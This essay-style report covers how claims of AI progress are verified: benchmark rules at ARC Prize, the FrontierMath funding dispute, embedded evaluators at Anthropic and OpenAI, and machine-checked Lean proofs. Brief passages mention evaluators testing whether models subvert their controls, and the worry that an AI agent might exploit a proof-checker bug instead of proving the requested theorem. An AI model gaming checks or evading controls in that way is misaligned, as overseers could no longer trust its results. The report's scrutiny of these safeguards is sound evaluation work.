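Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that newer optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. They worked out how to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for model size. With these rules, three newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules their advantage quickly disappeared.

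The two studies can disagree so much because speed is a very sensitive measure. Researchers grade these models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, which falls very slowly as computing power increases. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −α, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a change in computing power of

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

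Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, at which a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computing power. By the same relationship, the difference between an advantage of 1.4 times and one of 1.1 times is only about 1.2% in loss, which a slightly wrong learning rate could easily cause. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and describe a full check of these predictions only for AdamW. Errors in the predicted settings may therefore partly explain why they found that the advantage shrinks. Both studies support an advantage of 1.3 or 1.4 times in small models, well below the claims of 2 times.

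Some advantages grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that an LSTM, an older type of network for processing text, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A comparison limited to small models would have greatly understated the value of the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use.

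A comparison at one model size can't show whether a method will matter for the largest systems. Tests at three or four sizes at least show whether its advantage grows or shrinks with scale, but a trend measured up to one billion parameters is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### The objection that equal budgets favour mature methods

Defenders of new methods reasonably object that equal tuning budgets still favor older methods. Thousands of people have spent years finding good settings for transformers and AdamW, so a baseline built on them starts far ahead even if each side gets a hundred tuning runs. A strict rule of equal budgets could lead researchers to abandon good ideas before anyone has learned how to use them.

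HRM provides some evidence for this view. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, noticed that HRM learns when to stop, but that the released code ignored this during testing and always ran the maximum number of passes. When they let HRM stop by itself, its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles rose from about 55% to above 90%, because it no longer spoiled answers it had already got right. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, reached 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to the training data, which alone raised accuracy to 59.9%, and by combining guesses from altered inputs and several saved versions of the network. The extra guesses use more computing power, so their result doesn't purely measure potential that the original test missed. Still, HRM's first Sudoku score badly understated what the method could do.

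But these improvements don't show that the hierarchy helps. When Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to keep the model the same size, it did about as well. Further work on the new method revealed the strength of its loop, which an ordinary transformer can also use. When tuning improves a new method, researchers should therefore apply the same improvements to the baseline wherever they fit.

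Defenders of any failed method can always object that it needed more tuning. Evaluators can limit this objection by publishing how each method's score rises with the number of settings tried. If the new method is behind but still improving while the baseline has levelled off, further work is reasonable. If both have levelled off, the claim that the new method only needs more tuning is much weaker. The purpose of the comparison also matters. A company about to train a large model needs to know which method works best with current knowledge, but a research funder may sensibly pay for one that is currently worse.

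Another safeguard, proposed by Neri and colleagues, is to decide beforehand what each possible result would mean. They tested whether an extra level of repetition inside HRM and similar models would help. On a single-GPU budget, their versions of the Tiny Recursive Model got none of the 419 test grids right at the first attempt, with or without the extra level. Because scores of zero in both cases cannot show whether the extra level helps, the researchers left the question open instead of declaring the idea a failure.

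For a follow-up, they propose choosing the smallest improvement worth having, the number of seeds and the control experiments before the final test. A gain of at least that size, repeated across seeds and still present in the controls, would support the idea. Results precise enough to rule out such a gain would count against it. The question would stay open if the baseline again solved too few puzzles or the results varied too much.

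## Independent testing and who can do it

ARC Prize could examine HRM's components because Sapient had published the code. Leading AI companies rarely publish the trained networks of their best models, so outsiders mostly test these models by sending questions over the internet to computers that the companies control. A model's developers are therefore often the people best placed to check claims about it.

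### Five questions about independence

An independent test is run by people who neither built the system nor gain from its score. Hardly any test of a large commercial model fully meets this definition, so it is more useful to ask who pays for the test, who holds the tasks, who runs the system, who may publish the result, and who can redact it.

A tester that depends on a company's support has a reason to go easy on the company, even if that support isn't money. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But METR also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have given it tokens and access to their models, and an evaluator can't do much without access.

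Anyone who has the test tasks can train a model on them or pick the version that scores best. Whoever runs the system chooses the settings and can leave out a bad run without saying so. If a company can block publication, readers can be misled even when every test is honest, because they hear only about the good results. Redaction is less serious because the conclusion is still published, but readers lose some of the reasons for believing it.

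ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra was partly independent. ARC Prize held the games, ran the test and published the results, but the model ran on OpenAI's computers, and one of the two harnesses used memory features that OpenAI had designed.

### Rerunning, replicating and auditing

Repeating the same test on the same system catches mistakes, lucky runs and settings the developer forgot to mention. It doesn't catch contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will do just as well the second time. It also requires the original system, which a company may have changed or withdrawn since the announcement.

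Replicating a method means building it again from its published description. If another laboratory gets the same result, the description contains everything that matters. A failure is harder to interpret, since the second team may have made a mistake or used slightly different training conditions. Other laboratories can replicate small research systems like HRM, but they mostly can't replicate the largest models, because companies keep their training methods secret and few others could afford to repeat the training.

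Auditing means examining a company's internal evidence, such as training records, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Some claims can only be checked this way. If a company says that its research has sped up, for example, an outsider cannot check this by testing a finished model. Audits are limited because the auditor sees only what the company hands over.

Access alone does not qualify someone to test an AI system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports remarks by Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

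### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize mainly reruns scores, and its published rules are unusually detailed. Only results on its hidden tasks count as verified.

| Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice and development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the servers of the companies it tests | Official scores of commercial models, and checks on outside methods |
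| Private | A few trusted people | Final ranking in the ARC Prize competition |

Scores from 2024 show why the hidden tasks matter. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared two systems on ARC-AGI-1. On the public puzzles, icecuber, a program from an earlier competition, scored 39%, and a system by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which had a language model write many candidate programs for each puzzle, scored 42%. On the semi-private puzzles, icecuber dropped to 17% and Greenblatt's system scored 43%.

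Under its current rules, ARC Prize accepts an outside method's score on ARC-AGI-1 only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other. Icecuber's 22-point drop would fail, while HRM's 9-point drop would just pass. A limit measured in points is easier for low-scoring systems to meet. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost nearly half its score, but its drop from 9% to 5% is well within the limit.

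A researcher with a new method first enters a community leaderboard, where ARC Prize doesn't normally check the scores. The foundation's board selects exceptional entries for verification. Staff then read the code to make sure that it doesn't record the tasks or send them anywhere unknown. They swap the hidden tasks into the researcher's notebook on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming competitions, and start the run, which must finish within 12 hours without further help. The run may cost at most $10,000, of which ARC Prize refunds up to $2,500 for a new high score. Researchers can spend any amount on training beforehand.

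The method must also be open source, with everything needed to run it made public, so that other people can examine it after ARC Prize has rerun the score. Commercial models are exempt. The exemption is practical, since the leaderboard would be of little interest without the leading models, but it lets OpenAI and Google get a verified score while keeping their methods secret, which a start-up can't do by this route.

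For commercial models, ARC Prize requires that the service earn more than $10 million a month. This is meant to rule out models that are good only at ARC puzzles, since a company with many paying customers needs a model that can do more. But such a company can easily afford to train a general model on millions of ARC-like puzzles as well, and ARC Prize suspects this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark.

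The $10,000 limit is supposed to apply to commercial models too. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that, and the most expensive cost nearly $50,000. ARC Prize may have paid less, because it calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies, but the policy doesn't mention an exception.

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that takes donations from the laboratories it tests, and its policy limits this financial conflict about as well as one could expect. It discloses its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks. Board members and staff with an interest in a laboratory, including a job offer, take no part in decisions about it. Three professors review the policy, but not the individual results. ARC Prize doesn't delay results at a sponsor's request, and it publishes the score of an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, but the policy sets no deadline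 if the company never releases the model.

ARC Prize pays competition winners only if they publish their code, and since 2025 entrants have had to share it before seeing their final score. If entrants saw their scores first, a team in first place could decide that its method was worth more than the prize and keep the method secret.

### Why hidden tasks can leak

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the company's computers in a form the model can read. Companies often keep records of such requests to investigate abuse or fix faults. If somebody later adds those records to a training set, the puzzles leak even though nobody decided to cheat. ARC Prize doesn't send the answers, but the company's staff or a stronger model could work them out.

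ARC Prize's main protection is a contract in which the company agrees not to retain the data. It also keeps web search off, because a model might put part of a task into a query. But an outsider has no good way to confirm that a company has deleted the data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, concedes that the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 carry some risk for this reason, as the term "semi-private" implies.

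The ARC Prize Foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models should do somewhat better on them, and a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when models become good enough to solve nearly all the tasks in both sets. The foundation's other defence is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

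Scores also leak information. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model, each of which solves any given puzzle half the time. On 120 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 1.9 standard errors above the average, which is 58% or 59% instead of 50%. A developer that tested all 20 versions and released only the top scorer would gain more than eight points without seeing any of the puzzles. ARC Prize therefore tells companies that its tests are not a development tool.

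Testers who run the model on their own computers avoid the first problem. They can do this when a company publishes the model's weights, but the leading companies guard theirs closely. One side has to hand over something it would prefer to keep secret, and so far the testers have done so.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The problems were unpublished, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models solved fewer than 2%. Epoch AI held the problems but deliberately gave most of them away that year.

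On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's benchmark. At about the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark, which earlier versions had not mentioned. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone complained on the LessWrong forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the work.

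OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still completing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Under its contract, Epoch could not disclose the arrangement until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the 25% score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

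Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But it could have benefited without doing so, because a developer with the problems and answers can also use them to choose between versions of a model or decide how long it should reason. OpenAI paid for the tasks, held most of them, ran the system and announced the score, so the 25% was not an independent result on four of the five questions, though Epoch's name on the benchmark made it look like one.

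The 50-problem holdout set is too small to detect a modest advantage from having the solutions, though it could reveal wholesale memorisation. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and its true ability on the other 50 were the same, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 percentage points. The holdout score would have to fall to about 12% before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

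Epoch ran its own test of o3 after OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and o3 scored about 10%. This neither confirmed nor refuted the 25% OpenAI had reported in December, though some people took it as proof that the earlier figure was false. Epoch couldn't test the December system, which differed from the released model, and OpenAI had probably let that system use much more computing power. Epoch also used a newer and larger selection of problems. Its result was still a good guide to the performance customers would get.

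Writing hundreds of research-level problems is expensive, and AI companies are among the few organisations with the money and a reason to spend it. Epoch's secrecy damaged its reputation more than the funding did. If Epoch had said in November who was paying and who had the answers, readers could have discounted the score.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a released model also reveals little about a company's unreleased models, such as the internal OpenAI model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, makes this argument about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, long before outsiders receive the finished version. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures,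 which nobody can examine by questioning a model.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. It also set out criteria for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

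The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to EconoTimes, they can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee.

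OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Between them, the groups will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring, and the alignment of its models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

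| Evaluator | Length and staff | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | 11 weeks; the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | Internal scores, computing and staffing data, and interviews | Its conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff | Internal tools and information about risk | Its findings, with redactions in set categories |
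| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; six staff | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Public reports, subject to redaction and delay, and an account of its own limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Its assessment, subject to redaction and delay |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the deal. An evaluator with this right can at least report what it could not access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise set out the conditions for its staff before the work began.

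OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks highly of the four groups and is glad that OpenAI chose to run the pilot, but he agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge.

The bank comparison is too generous to both companies. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI can end these arrangements. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and they also share a research centre with some of them. Gyges suspects that METR would have to withdraw if it were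 held to the legal standards for accountants.

Those are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since few people know enough to do this work and most of them have friends in the industry. A government could supply the authority METR lacks, and Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

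### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Most of this embedded work concerns safety, but one project examined progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason.

METR's staff saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and surveys of employees, and they interviewed about 15 people. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore audited Anthropic's records but did not rerun the benchmarks.

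METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

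The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called that guess substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Researchers who run ten experiments in the time of one may still see all ten fail, and an experiment that was written quickly may have to wait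 for a free computer.

The benchmark figures alone do not establish the headline number, since 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration and 2.9 would mean a great deal. METR also based its judgment on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It did so in a table, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

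Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had reached no conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The audit found a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that no outsider could have found. The public report said in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible, although the company considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.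 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could make this comparison because it had both versions, as it did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It cautioned at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. An auditor who relies on a company's records can catch a careless or slanted summary of those records much more easily than a false record.

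### Secrecy against publication

Anthropic says it does not publish everything its evaluators see because some of the information could help people with bad intentions and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company said the redactions in METR's assessment protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

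Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they share. The best evidence about why a company's research is speeding up is a description of what is working, which rivals would also like to read. Anyone who wants AI development to slow down should also hesitate before demanding that companies publish it. It is also reasonable to worry about the evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

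A company that decides alone which information is too sensitive to publish will be tempted to withhold embarrassing facts too, and readers can't tell the difference. Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. It isn't obvious whether the sale would have pushed the company to emphasise or downplay rapid progress, which attracts investors but also alarms regulators. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

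In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in her own name and not for her employer, raises the deeper objection that auditing makes sense where people agree on what counts as evidence, but there are no settled methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish only verdicts, other researchers can't argue with the reasoning, and the methods never become settled. METR's assessment supports this. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reader might have reached a different number.

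How much secrecy is acceptable should depend on the claim. A company that announces a test score needs little, because it can disclose the settings, the cost and the number of runs without revealing how it trained the model. Claims about internal research do require some secrecy, and some loss of evidence is probably unavoidable. Even then, a second group of evaluators could examine the same material and report whether it agreed with the first, and a neutral person could rule on disputed redactions. Companies could also release the evidence after a year or so, when it would be less useful to rivals but would still help others judge whether the evaluators had been right.

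### Settling AGI by contract

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to agree on who could certify AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it gained rights to OpenAI's technology, but only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The board had a great deal to gain from declaring AGI, because that would have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, from OpenAI's most valuable work.

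In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach it when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but a narrow product that everybody needs could earn $100 billion, and a machine as capable as any person might earn little if competitors gave away similar ones. The reported wording also refers to what the systems could earn, so applying it would require a forecast that is open to dispute.

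Under a new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, so less depended on the decision than before.

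In their announcement, the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what definition they would apply or what evidence they would see. The arrangement had one advantage over most AI testing because the two parties wanted opposite answers. OpenAI would have had good reason to show the panel its best results, and Microsoft to look for flaws in them.

Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel of experts, but no panel ever ruled. In April 2026 the companies changed their agreement again so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technology's progress. That change appears to have ended the clause, which fits Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything. Nobody therefore had to check his claim when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

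## Announcing results before they are verified

Most claims of progress reach the public as Brockman's did, without review by a panel or referee. A team checks its result internally, and the company then describes it in a blog post, on social media or at a press briefing. The company may first send reporters a draft under embargo, meaning they agree not to publish before a set time. Outsiders can't start checking the claim until they have a written proof, access to the model or something else they can test. If they find a mistake, the company should correct or withdraw the claim. Academic journals do some checking before publication, but referees can take months or even years over a difficult proof, and researchers in AI and mathematics usually post their papers online long before the review is finished.

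### Why corrections reach fewer people

An announcement can interest anyone, while a correction mostly interests people who remember the announcement. Even a moderate difference in interest can greatly change how many people are reached when readers share what they read. Suppose 10,000 people see a claim directly and each reader passes it on to 0.9 new readers on average. The claim reaches 10,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 100,000 people. A correction that starts with the same number of readers, each of whom passes it on to 0.5 others on average, reaches only 20,000. Corrections usually start with fewer readers as well, because companies hold press briefings for results and put corrections in footnotes and change logs.

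Copies of a claim also stay the same when the original changes. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a 2025 paper that researchers cited hundreds of times and people shared widely online before the publisher retracted it. Chatbots can keep retracted papers in circulation. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It drew on retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in only three. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones that search the web may do better. These cases don't measure how many people saw a correction, but they show that a claim can stay in use after it is retracted.

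### Cold fusion and the perceptron

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a flask at room temperature. No journal had yet published their paper. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on something similar, and the two groups had agreed to submit papers together the next day. The University of Utah went ahead alone, partly to protect its priority and patents.

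Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment with few details, and some also made hasty announcements. Georgia Tech reported detecting neutrons, a sign of fusion, but withdrew the report within days because its detector had been reacting to heat. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research in April. By early May, physicists at Caltech had reported no effect, and in November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source.

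The perceptron was a different kind of failure, because the demonstration was genuine. In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, showed reporters a computer that learned in about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy also promised that a version that could read and write would be ready in about a year, at a cost of about $100,000. Outside checks work well on a result but much less well on what a speaker infers from it. Anyone could have repeated the card test and got the same result, but that would have given almost no evidence about whether such a machine could become conscious.

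### Why people announce early

Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first, so even a careful team has a reason to hurry. Suppose a team is 90% sure of a result and a month of checking would settle whether it is right, but there is a one-in-three chance that a rival publishes during that month. The team has a 90% chance of earning the credit if it announces now and a 60% chance (0.9 × 2/3) if it waits. Announcing now raises its chance of earning the credit by 30 percentage points but carries a 10% risk of a public mistake. Waiting is the better choice only if the harm from the mistake would be more than three times the value of the credit.

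Companies also have reason to announce early because a striking result helps them raise money, win customers and hire researchers, who like to work where the best results come from. Companies seldom give recruitment or investment as the reason for an announcement, so the evidence for these motives is mostly circumstantial. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the company's Navier–Stokes proof at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is a lot to spend on one theorem, especially since OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, but it is not a lot to spend on worldwide publicity.

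Rivalry shortens the time for checking even when nobody has published anything. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough to make someone search for it with AI agents. If the same is true of mathematics, a team that lets slip that it has solved a problem may have only days before somebody else solves it too.

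### Four announcements of mathematical results

Mathematics is a good place to compare announcements because people can usually agree, sooner or later, on whether a proof is right.

| Announcement | First public form | What outsiders could check | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Erdős problems | Posts on X | The problems named and the existing papers | Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems | Staff withdrew the claim within days |
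| 8 September 2026: Navier–Stokes | Press briefing | A write-up and Lean files, released the same day | OpenAI, using Lean, then anyone with the files | The proof stands, but the credit is in dispute |
| 6 October 2026: 722 manuscripts | Public repository | All the papers, with Lean code for about 45% | Lean for some, readers for the rest | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within two days |
| 20 November 2026: Riemann hypothesis | Public Lean library | 17 million lines of code | The Lean and Mathlib communities | Certified the next day |

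The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of them are still open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff, including the vice president Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, some of them long before. The staff would have avoided the exaggeration if they had taken a day to ask Bloom before posting. Finding the solutions was still useful, since Bloom had missed those papers, but the exaggeration got most of the attention.

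The Navier–Stokes case is more complicated. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems, using several AI models, including OpenAI's. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that such a fluid can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on it. They held the result back to write a version people could read.

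On 1 September, OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set its agents to work on all the open problems. In 88 hours, about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, can blow up too. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

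After learning that OpenAI had heard of their progress, Buckmaster and Alpöge hurriedly released three papers just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster called one of them "AI slop" and apologised for it. OpenAI briefed reporters about 12 hours later. That evening, Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted Lean files but OpenAI had not yet posted anything. OpenAI released its write-up and Lean files before the day was over, but the first news stories had to rely on the company's word.

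In October OpenAI did release the evidence with the claim. It posted 722 manuscripts by the same internal model and warned that some results without a formal version could have problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one of the withdrawn papers also undermined the other two, which used its construction. All three came without Lean code. OpenAI revised 14 more papers, mostly to repair proofs and correct statements, so it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 (2.4%) within two days. This is a minimum, since few people can have read most of the papers by then, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors.

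Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Lean code he had produced with Claude. People could therefore check it without waiting for a readable paper. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the library, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct.

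### What a machine-checked proof settles

In Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true exactly as written, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

But the words "checked in Lean" can mean less than this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code written by AI needs some tests first, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers. The Riemann proof passed all of them:

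1. **The formal statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people got the same result from it.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found that they were identical.
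4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The tests also guard against cheating by adding the desired result to Lean as an axiom, which would let the kernel accept a one-line proof of it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing the axioms behind the five main theorems and finding only three, all standard. He also compiled all 175,187 parts of the library without errors on the day of its release.

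A proof checker can have bugs, and researchers found several in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, when AI had become good at finding such flaws. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, but Breitner hadn't seen an agent do so unless told to. The main protection is to use several checkers, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each of three checkers, and their bugs were unrelated, its chance of passing all three would be one in a billion. If all three had copied the same mistake, the chance would still be one in a thousand.

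Breitner therefore supervised Claude in building a checker with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler that turns the checker into a working program could still introduce errors, so there is a second version in a different language, Rust. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. It is now hardly reasonable to doubt that the formal statement is true.

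### What it leaves open

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis amounts to

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of the complex number s. The zeta function is zero at every negative even number, so a statement that did not exclude them would be false and have no valid proof. A statement that excludes too much is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes and therefore no exceptions.

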